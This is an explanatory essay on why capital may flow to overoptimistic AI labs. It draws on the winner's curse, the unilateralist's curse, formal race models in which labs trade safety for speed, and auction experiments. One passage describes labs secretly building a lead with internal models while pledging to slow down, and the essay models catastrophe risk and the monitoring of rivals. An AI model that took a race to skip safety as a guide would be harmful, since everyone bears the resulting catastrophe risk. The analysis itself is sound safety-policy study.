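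How founders choose to raise money is another clue to what they believe. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if its plan works and $10 billion if it fails. The founder thinks the plan has a 50 per cent chance of working, and investors think 20 per cent. To raise $10 billion by selling shares, the founder has to sell about 36 per cent of the company, which the founder thinks is worth nearly $20 billion. A $10 billion loan costs only $10 billion, ignoring interest, because the company could repay it even if the plan failed. Coelho and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why optimistic founders prefer debt.

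A founder who sells a large stake may therefore be less optimistic than one who insists on borrowing. In AI, selling a stake is weak evidence of lower optimism, because a lab that fails might have little left to repay a loan, so founders may have to sell shares.

### Choosing the plan one overrates

Founders also have to choose what to build and how, and *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that this choice alone can make people overoptimistic. Suppose several founders start with different beliefs about which methods work, and each picks the one they think is most likely to succeed. Each is more likely to pick a method they overrate than one they underrate, even if their estimates are right on average.

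*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for a closely related effect. Someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good options overrates it on average by about 0.85 standard deviations of their estimation error. With 30 options, the average is about two standard deviations. Suppose a lab has three plans for keeping a powerful model under control, each with a 60 per cent chance of working, and its estimates of those chances have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan it picks will look about 68 or 69 per cent likely to work. With 30 such plans, the figure would be about 80 per cent.

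A lab that knew about this effect could lower its estimate for the plan it chose. Van den Steen's founders don't, because each trusts their own starting beliefs. He shows that they also credit success to their own choice, blame failure on outside events, and overestimate how much control they have over the result. A founder like this could fail several times without becoming much less confident.

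Van den Steen's argument is more relevant to alignment risk than the others because it applies to the choice of a safety method as well as a business plan. But even a lab that chose its safety plan with great care, or never raised outside money, would tend to overrate that plan.

### Why overconfident founders persist

Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, explain why overconfident founders might not become rarer over time, even if they fail more often. Suppose people decide one after another whether to try a new technology, and each has a little private information. Once several have turned it down, the next person may sensibly do the same, whatever their own information suggests. People who follow the crowd don't reveal their own information, so the whole group can keep making the same mistake.

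An overconfident person ignores the crowd and acts on their own information, so other people can learn from what they do. Overconfident people fail more often, but a group that includes some of them makes better decisions than a group with none. The best proportion depends on the size of the group, how overconfident these members are, and how accurate people's private information is.

By this reasoning, investors as a whole could benefit from funding a few founders whom most experts think are wrong. This argument is weaker when a failure can harm everyone. In Bernardo and Welch's model, the overconfident are harmed by their own mistakes, and others in the group learn from those mistakes. If a lab lost control of a dangerous system, people who had avoided the lab's approach could suffer as much as the lab and might have no chance to apply what they learned.

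### Sincere and strategic optimism

A founder may forecast AGI within two years because they believe it, or because it helps them raise money. Critics of AI companies often argue that a lab in danger of bankruptcy will say AGI is close whatever its leaders think. Others reply that serious investors are hard to fool for long. Researchers may be easier to mislead, since a well-paid job at a lab can be good for them even if AGI never arrives.

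Whether a founder's optimism is sincere affects safety. A founder who sincerely expects AGI to be easy to control may see no point in a long test. One who is only pretending knows that the test matters and could still run it. But a founder who has promised investors a release date may feel obliged to meet it, so even insincere forecasts can put a lab under pressure.

Investors try to spot founders who exaggerate, and this may favour sincere optimists. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the best way to persuade others of a claim is to believe it. They are discussing how optimism might have helped people attract mates, but the point also applies to raising money. An investor who rejects everyone who seems to be bluffing will be left with realistic founders and founders who believe their own exaggerations.

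Founders can show that they are sincere by keeping a large stake in the company, signing contracts they could not afford if growth slowed, or putting in their own money. None of these shows that they are right. A founder's private forecasts would be better evidence of sincerity, especially those written for planning. A lab that told investors to expect AGI in two years while basing its own budget on ten years would be exaggerating.

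Coelho and colleagues note that when rivals can observe a firm's optimism, it can work as a commitment to expand, which may lead them to hold back. Bluffing would have the same effect only if rivals believed the bluff.

### What can correct the optimism

Investors can limit their losses by providing money in stages. Landier and Thesmar study short-term loans, which let an investor take control if a business does badly. A founder who feels certain of meeting next year's target will readily agree to lose control if they miss it. In a large dataset of entrepreneurs, the optimists did use more short-term debt, and their firms grew less, made less profit and closed sooner. Optimists therefore still get funding under this system, but they may soon lose it.

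Many labs raise money in rounds, which gives investors a chance to stop funding them. Investors can easily check whether a lab has met a target for revenue or model performance, but will find it harder to judge whether it has tested its models well enough. If they make the next round depend on sales, staged finance could correct a lab's optimism about revenue but also give it a reason to cut its testing short.

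Due diligence, the checks investors make before committing money, can expose false accounts and weak sales. It works less well on forecasts of AGI, which has no sales to check yet. It also does more to protect investors than to change who applies for funding. In de Meza and Southey's model, banks judge borrowers well but still lend mostly to optimists.

A founder who repeatedly misses forecasts should find it harder to raise money, but this check works best when results come quickly and the founder will need investors again. Someone who promises AGI by a certain date can raise several rounds before that date, and by then may be rich enough not to need another. If the company's value has risen in the meantime, early investors may be happy even though the forecast was wrong.

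Listing on a stock exchange lets sceptics sell a company's shares short. In the ten-investor example, short selling cut the price from $8 billion to $5 billion. However, short sellers pay to borrow shares, and if the price keeps rising they may have to close their positions before events prove them right. Many large funds are not allowed to sell short. A listing also makes shares easier to resell, which drives up the price in Harrison and Kreps's model. A listing could therefore raise or lower the price overall.

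*Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (2015) models optimistic founders who keep some shares and sell the rest to the public cheaply to show that the company is good. In that case, their optimism makes them worse off but can benefit outside investors.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can pay for much of its AI work from the profits of its other businesses. It can stay at the frontier without finding the most optimistic investors, so selection through the capital market should affect it less than it affects a lab that depends on outside money. If companies like Alphabet tested their models no more thoroughly than labs that had to raise money, that would count against the selection explanation. Companies that fund themselves may have other problems, since managers spending a company's own cash face fewer outside checks, and overconfident chief executives are a familiar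 explanation for bad takeovers.

### Does raising money select for people who take risks?

A commenter on an online forum about AI risk went further, suggesting that the process of raising enough money to run a frontier lab may filter out anyone who would aspire to certain principles of restraint. These included seeking broad and legitimate authority for risky decisions, and imposing serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence that the benefits were greater.

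The theories give this claim some support. They suggest that people who seek large sums will, on average, expect more from their projects than people who don't, and that when investors disagree, some can fund those projects at prices most of the market would reject. But this is a tendency and may not hold for every founder who succeeds. A person might also raise money for a lab because they fear what less careful people would do with AGI.

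The models are also about beliefs, while the forum claim is about character. Coelho and colleagues distinguish optimism (expecting too much) from a willingness to gamble at known odds and from overconfidence (being too sure of a forecast). A founder could have any one of these without the others, and none of them is the same as being willing to put other people in danger.

Optimism about the payoff could even make a founder more careful. A founder who expects their company to be worth trillions of dollars has more to lose from an accident that destroys it than one who expects a few billion. The founder might still take the risk if losing the payoff to a rival seemed more likely than an accident.

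## Models of AI races in which speed is bought with risk

Capital may go to the labs that expect the most from AGI, but how much risk those labs take also depends on how they judge the danger and how much pressure a race puts on them. Most models study only one of these last two factors.

### When the least worried lab decides

Suppose five labs each decide whether to release a powerful system. The true chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and each lab's estimate is wrong by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five averages only 10 per cent. If each lab releases the system only when it estimates the risk to be below 10 per cent, any one lab has a one in six chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one lab does so is about 60 per cent with five labs and 84 per cent with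 ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, so the person with the highest opinion of the action decides whether it happens. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and lowers the temperature for all of them.

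The unilateralist's curse has the same mathematics as the winner's curse, but the motives differ. Bidders at an auction want a good deal for themselves, whereas everyone in the unilateralist's curse wants what is best for all and disagrees only about what that is. An auction winner also bears the loss from its own mistake, while in the unilateralist's curse the loss falls on everyone.

The remedy resembles bid shading. Before acting alone, a person should ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same action and rejected it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best rule when projects are as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are as large as the differences between projects. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the project's estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only when their estimate is at least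 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

Armstrong (2016) accepts this argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite doubts, because later trials will look for side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their case for restraint. But history is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody would have survived, because we could not be here to study it if one had happened.

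AI differs from the sulphate example because few organisations can afford to build a frontier system. Investors decide which labs get the chance, and may choose labs for their hopes about the payoff rather than their views on the danger.

### Whether high hopes go with low fears

The lab most hopeful about the payoff from AGI may also be the least worried about its risk, depending on how labs' errors about the two are correlated. Suppose each of five labs makes one error about the payoff and another about the risk, both following a bell curve centred on zero. The correlation between the errors, r, runs from −1 (the labs that most overestimate the payoff most underestimate the risk) to +1 (the labs that most overestimate the payoff also most overestimate the risk).

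The lab with the highest payoff estimate wins the capital. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's average error about risk is:

r × (standard deviation of the risk errors) × 1.16

If the risk errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the true risk is 20 per cent, the results are:

| r | Winner's average error about risk | Winner's average estimate of risk |
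|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11.6 points | 8.4% |
| −0.5 | −5.8 points | 14.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| +0.5 | +5.8 points | 25.8% |

When r is −1, the lab with the highest estimate of the payoff also has the lowest estimate of the risk. When r is zero, the winner overestimates the payoff but is right about the risk on average. Adding labs makes the winner's error about the risk larger, whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. With ten labs and an r of −0.5, for instance, the winner underestimates the risk by 7.7 points.

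The sign of r has to be determined from evidence about what people at AI companies believe, because theory allows either sign. A founder who is optimistic by temperament might overestimate both profits and safety, which would make r negative. A founder who expects AI to become enormously powerful might expect both more profit and more danger, which would make r positive.

Even a positive r would not guarantee caution, because a lab that overestimates both the payoff and the risk might still think the gamble worthwhile.

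### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which no team is too optimistic. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

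For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.6. The winner's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

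Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the figure is above one.

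The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these cases, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it takes very few if a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to skip precautions.

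Extra teams usually add danger too. Each team then has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by making its own AI unsafe. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

### When the keenest competitor sets the pace

Only the winner's safety matters in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), any competitor can cause a catastrophe that harms them all. Each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A less restricted technology is stronger and more likely to win a Tullock contest, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted one crosses a threshold that nobody knows.

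The competitor that is most lax about safety determines the risk for everyone, so any competitor that is stricter lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All competitors therefore end up equally lax, even if some care much less about winning. The one that values winning most has the strongest reason to relax its precautions further, so its preferences alone determine how lax they all are.

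To write this as a formula, let N be the number of competitors and α the power in the Tullock contest, which says how much a lead matters. Let π be what winning is worth to the keenest competitor if a catastrophe costs it 1. The competitors can settle on a given level of looseness only if:

α × π × (N − 1) / [N × (N + π)] ≤ ε

Here ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions become 1 per cent looser. If that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 per cent, ε is 2. The left side reflects the gain from getting slightly ahead, and the right side reflects the added danger.

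Suppose that the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, that the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and that α is 3. Two competitors then accept a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If α is 30, so that a small lead is nearly decisive, they accept a 42 per cent chance. They accept these risks even though they judge the danger correctly and would gain little from winning. These are the safest equilibria in the model, and total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

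One competitor's optimism can endanger all the others. With three competitors and an α of 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.1 per cent. If one of them mistakenly doubles its estimate of the value of winning, and the others know this, the chance rises to 11.1 per cent.

This makes selection harder to detect. An observer who compared the three labs would find them all taking the same precautions, and might conclude that optimism made no difference. A more informative test would be whether every lab became less careful after an optimistic rival raised a large sum. Polborn notes that competitors might differ more if loosening restrictions also cost money, because those that cared much less about winning might then keep the restrictions in place.

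### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race even for a prize of negative expected value once the market passes a critical size. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of earning the lab that builds it $100 billion and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every lab $200 billion. Building it then loses a lab $20 billion on average, but staying out while a rival builds it loses $80 billion on average, because the lab faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the gain. Each lab would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it itself than let a rival do so.

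Wioletta Dziuda says such firms still race "because other firms are racing," according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work. The leaders of such a firm could sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it and supporting rules that would slow every lab.

In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make them safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

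### What labs know about each other

A race would be easier to stop if each lab could see when its rivals had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

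If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends before the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival would make no more progress. Such a firm overestimates how far ahead it can get. When even this firm would find another step too dangerous, a real firm knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does, so neither goes further. The technology always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

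In one example, two firms stop at 1.0 on a scale of technical progress if their market shares do not depend on their technology, but may reach anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 if the shares do.

Now suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster. If it is short enough, Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a technical condition, the race always ends. The race may still go too far, because each firm wants the other to stop first, but the expected excess is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

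Distrust can also keep a race going. Suppose each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever happens. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. Faster monitoring helps a firm prove that it has stopped, but a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At moderate trust, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop, while much faster monitoring would make one possible again.

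Selection and competitive pressure could combine. A rival whose leaders are convinced that AGI is safe looks to a cautious lab much like a firm that will never stop. If investors fund that rival, the cautious lab may race too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and AI is dangerous only when it gets ahead of that research. If the risk from racing is low enough, the firms always race when they start level. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

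In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the middle range covers effective disaster rates from 0.5 to 1.0. At a rate of 0.9, two firms that are level would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both slowed to the pace of safety research, and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340, so neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even though both would earn more if both did.

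In this model, firms that think the risk is low will race. If the true rate were 1.1 but both firms believed it was 0.4, they would race in conditions where well-informed firms would not both continue at full speed. Investors who favour labs that underestimate the risk could therefore start a race that accurate beliefs would have prevented.

Impatience also encourages racing, so a lab under financial strain may race even if its leaders see the danger clearly.

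Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI models that a lab uses internally before release. A lab that promised to slow down could secretly build a lead during that time. At intermediate levels of risk, labs can keep to a slower pace only if they release their models soon enough after building them. If the risk is low enough, they race however quickly they release their models, and if it is high enough, they can slow down even with long delays before release.

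### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. He models three labs during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The rule leaves out harm to other people and benefits to customers.

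The difference comes from how much each lab requires the hazard to fall before it will delay another month. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard, the danger added up over the period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab waits only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 compensates for delayed profits, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest, since a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning the market.

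The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement under the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 per cent.

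The order in which Gan removes the causes matters because they multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger finds every advantage of speed three times as attractive relative to the danger it counts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 per cent when Gan removes the contest first and 20 per cent when he removes it second, an average of 44 per cent.

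In the model, competition alone produces the whole gap between 18 and 69 months. The labs understand both the prize and the danger, so the gap doesn't involve a winner's curse.

However, much of the result depends on Gan's inputs. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set the importance of a lead to produce that split. The losses from waiting and the uncounted danger could explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest had to account for the rest. The method fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because then no value for the importance of a lead produces that split. Gan describes his figures as illustrative.

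### Why the models disagree about adding competitors

The models give different answers about whether a race with more competitors is more dangerous:

| Model | Effect of more competitors | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | Each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by being unsafe |
| Polborn | Less danger once there are two | A small lead is less likely to beat all the others |
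| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | Firms move a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed |
| Gan | More danger in the cases he calculates | Each lab counts less of the danger, or each new lab adds its own |

Much of the disagreement is about how much a competitor that was unlikely to win loses in a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster, so a disaster makes it worse off only if it would otherwise have won. In Polborn's model, every competitor loses its life or something equally valuable, and "dead is dead", in his words, however many others die. Adding competitors leaves that loss unchanged but shrinks the gain from edging ahead, so two competitors are the worst case.

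His result holds only if the keenest competitor values winning no more than it fears a catastrophe. If it values winning more, it mainly fears losing its expected share of the prize, which shrinks as others join. Three competitors can then find it harder than two to agree on a safe level. A company's shareholders, who can lose only their investment, may fit this case better than a founder who fears for their own life.

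The models also differ in whether a new competitor adds resources to the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own compute. If each lab is also a separate source of danger, labs may spend less on research as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

In the examples above, moving from three competitors to two slightly raises the chance of catastrophe in Polborn's model, from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent, but lowers it in Gan's from 75 to 53 per cent. The models rest on very different assumptions, so the larger change in Gan's does not show that Gan is right. Polborn agrees that a single developer would be safer than two.

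### What the models assume about risk

Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan each model competitors who agree on how their actions affect danger. This assumption makes competitive pressure easier to study, but it leaves out the disagreement that selection depends on. None of these models shows that capital goes to labs that underestimate risk.

Real developers may not know the danger even roughly. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, was prepared to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. A later hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they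 had misjudged one of its ingredients.

If labs make mistakes of this kind, they could disagree widely about the risk even if they all calculate carefully. Their safety records would be weak evidence of which lab was right until something went wrong.

### What could slow a race

**Common rules.** Gan finds that a rule for every lab works much better than restraint by one. If one lab alone slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 57 per cent, but only by about a quarter as much as under the rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm can persuade its rivals to slow down by making a credible commitment, whereas in Gan's main case a small cut by one lab has almost no effect on the others.

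Rules that only require safety work would help less than limits on speed. Gan finds that making every lab spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 per cent, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. Labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising research to 75 per cent of their compute. He therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

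A common rule could also correct for selection. In the five-lab example, a regulator who averaged the labs' estimates would put the risk at about 20 per cent, while the least worried lab would put it at 10 per cent.

**Faster monitoring.** Fudenberg and Koh find that labs can restrain themselves more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing, but Armstrong and colleagues find in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can learn only how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond over time, so each can promise to slow down for as long as the other does. Monitoring should therefore help most when labs can act on what they see, and when they can see whether a rival has slowed down as well as how close that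 rival is.

Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

Consolidation into fewer labs would reduce the danger in most of these models and would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. With two labs instead of five, the lowest estimate in the first example would average 15 per cent instead of 10. But this assumes that the two remaining labs are a fair sample of the five. If the other three closed because they could not raise enough money, the most optimistic lab would still be in the race.

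According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The economists also find that a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more careful.

*The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that a race to AGI will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But the threat of being sued after a catastrophe might not be enough, since a lab and its insurers could not pay for the damage.

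A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* studies the idea with a race model that uses the same concept of enmity as *Racing to the Precipice*. Labs have less reason to take risks to win if the losers receive part of the winner's profits.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a rough idea of how much sharing might be needed. If five labs compete and the winner keeps everything, enmity is 1. To lower it to 0.5, each loser must receive half as much as the winner, so the winner keeps a third of the profits and each loser gets a sixth. In the cases above, this lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent if labs know nobody's capability, and from 67 to 45 per cent if they know everyone's.

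Giving the winner's money to the public instead would not help in that example, because the losing labs would still receive nothing and losing would remain as bad for them as a disaster. It would help in Gan's model, where labs keep something of value even if they lose. Cutting the winner's prize by two thirds in that model, with everything else unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

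If only one lab adopted a windfall clause, it would have less to offer its investors, who might put their money into a rival without one. The clause would therefore work best if every lab had to adopt it.

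## Laboratory experiments on overbidding and on racing

In most models of auctions and races, competitors work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can test whether people do this, because they know exactly what the prize is worth and what each bidder knows. After a real auction for oil rights or a company, it is hard to tell whether the winner misjudged the prize or was unlucky.

### Jars worth eight dollars

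In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran the coin jar auction with 419 business students at Boston University. Each of 12 classes made sealed bids for the value of four jars of pennies, nickels or paper clips. The researchers set a price for each clip. Every jar was worth $8, but the students did not know that. The researchers told them how many people were in their auction, from 4 to 26, and gave no results until the end.

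The students' guesses were too low on average, at $5.13. The winning bid, averaged over all the groups the researchers could have drawn from each class, was still $10.01, for an average loss of $2.01. Companies in an industry could likewise underestimate a prize on average while the winner overpays.

On average, students bid well below their own estimates, but a few very high bids strongly affected the results, so some people probably won because they failed to bid below their estimates.

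Students barely lowered their bids when they were less certain of the value. The researchers asked each student for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value, and each extra $1 in the width of that range was associated with a bid only 3 cents lower. The number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids, but each extra bidder raised the winning bid by about 18 cents, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extremely high guess.

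### Practice and the number of rivals

These students were beginners who had no chance to learn from their mistakes. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) gave bidders that chance by showing everyone the true value, all the bids and the winner's profit after each auction. They drew the value at random and gave each bidder an estimate within a known distance of it. A bidder could avoid any loss by bidding their estimate minus that distance. Bidders started with some cash and had to stop if they lost it all.

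Beginners did badly even with this feedback. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reports on 11 experiments in which the winner lost $2.57 on average over the first nine auctions, whereas bidding as theory recommends would have earned $1.90. About 41 per cent of the bidders went bankrupt.

People who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better, but on average they made a profit only in small groups:

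| Bidders in each auction | Winner's average profit | Profit if everyone bid as theory recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| 6 or 7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

In one series, bidders made an average of $7.53 per auction in groups of four, then lost $2.92 per auction in groups of five to seven. They bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously. Kagel concludes that they had learned how to bid in a particular setting but not the general principle. An investor who has done well in funding rounds with two or three serious bidders could make the same mistake when a lab attracts ten.

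### Construction executives

*A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) compared economics students with construction executives who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. To suit the executives, the researchers auctioned contracts to supply an item. The lowest bid won, and nobody knew exactly what the item would cost to supply, so the winner tended to be the person who most underestimated it.

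With four bidders, the students lost an average of 37 cents per auction and the executives lost $1.01, although in theory each group could have made a profit of slightly more than $5. The five executives' long experience of real bidding gave them little protection in an unfamiliar game. Because so few executives took part and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, the result doesn't show that executives are worse than students.

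When the researchers added two experienced students to make groups of seven, losses grew. The executives bid slightly more cautiously against more rivals, but not cautiously enough.

The researchers then announced the highest cost estimate that any bidder had received. The price of the contract rose by $2.91 over 11 auctions, because people learned from the announcement that they had been bidding too low. If everyone had bid according to theory, the announcement would have made them compete harder and lowered the price by $1.60. In an auction where people are buying, the same correction would lower the price. So if a lab's prospectus contained no bad news but still caused investors to offer less for its shares, that would be a sign that they had been overbidding.

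Dyer and colleagues asked how people who bid like this could stay in business. Part of the answer is that some construction firms are busier than others, so a low bid may come from a firm with idle workers rather than one that has misjudged the job. Firms can also renegotiate some contracts. The researchers also think the executives used rules of thumb that worked on building sites but not in the laboratory.

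### Why people make the mistake

In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation of the winner's curse called cursed equilibrium. As Charness and Levin (2007) describe it in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, each bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will bid high or low, but underestimates how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. Bidders who miss this connection entirely are called fully cursed, and those who see part of it are called partly cursed.

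In the example of five companies bidding for a $100 billion prize, with errors of up to $40 billion in either direction, a fully cursed company bids $16 billion below its estimate, while a company that understood the winner's curse would bid $40 billion below. The fully cursed company thinks the prize is worth its own estimate whether or not it wins, so it bids below that estimate only to leave itself a profit. Raising its bid by $1 billion increases its chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points, but it pays $1 billion more in the one case in five when it would have won anyway. At $16 billion below its estimate, the expected gain and cost, as the company sees them, are both $200 million, so it has no reason to bid higher.

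The same calculation for other numbers of fully cursed bidders gives these results:

| Bidders | Amount below own estimate | Winner's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40bn | +$26.7bn |
| 3 | $26.7bn | +$6.7bn |
| 5 | $16bn | −$10.7bn |
| 10 | $8bn | −$24.7bn |

Cursed bidders make money in small groups, lose money in large ones, and bid higher as more rivals join, much as Kagel and Levin's experienced bidders did.

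If the mistake is about what other people know, it should disappear when no other people are involved. Charness and Levin tested this with 388 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each person saw 100 face-down cards on a screen, worth 0 to 99 points, then made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the person paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. If the bid was lower, the person paid nothing and received nothing.

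The best bid is zero. Someone who bids 60, for example, gets a card only if it is worth 60 or less. Those cards are worth 30 on average and pay the bidder 45, so the bidder loses 15 on average. Yet the winner's curse persisted even without a rival bidder or a seller. The average bid ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment, and people bid zero only 8 to 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried a simpler version in which every card was worth either 0 or 99. The only sensible bids were zero and 99. Bidding 99 gave an even chance of gaining 49.5 points or losing 99. Even a fully cursed bidder should bid zero, but people did so only 30 to 59 per cent of the time. When the researchers offered 86 other people similar choices as plain gambles, 80 per cent chose the best one. Most of the high bidders in the card game therefore seem to have had trouble working out in advance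 what they could infer about a card's value from getting it, and were probably not bidding for the thrill.

People learned little over 30 rounds of the same game, and they tended to raise their bids after a round in which they got nothing.

Labs and investors usually negotiate in private, and these results suggest that the winner's curse could occur without an auction. If a founder knows more about a lab than the investor does and quickly accepts an offer, that is a reason to think the offer was too high.

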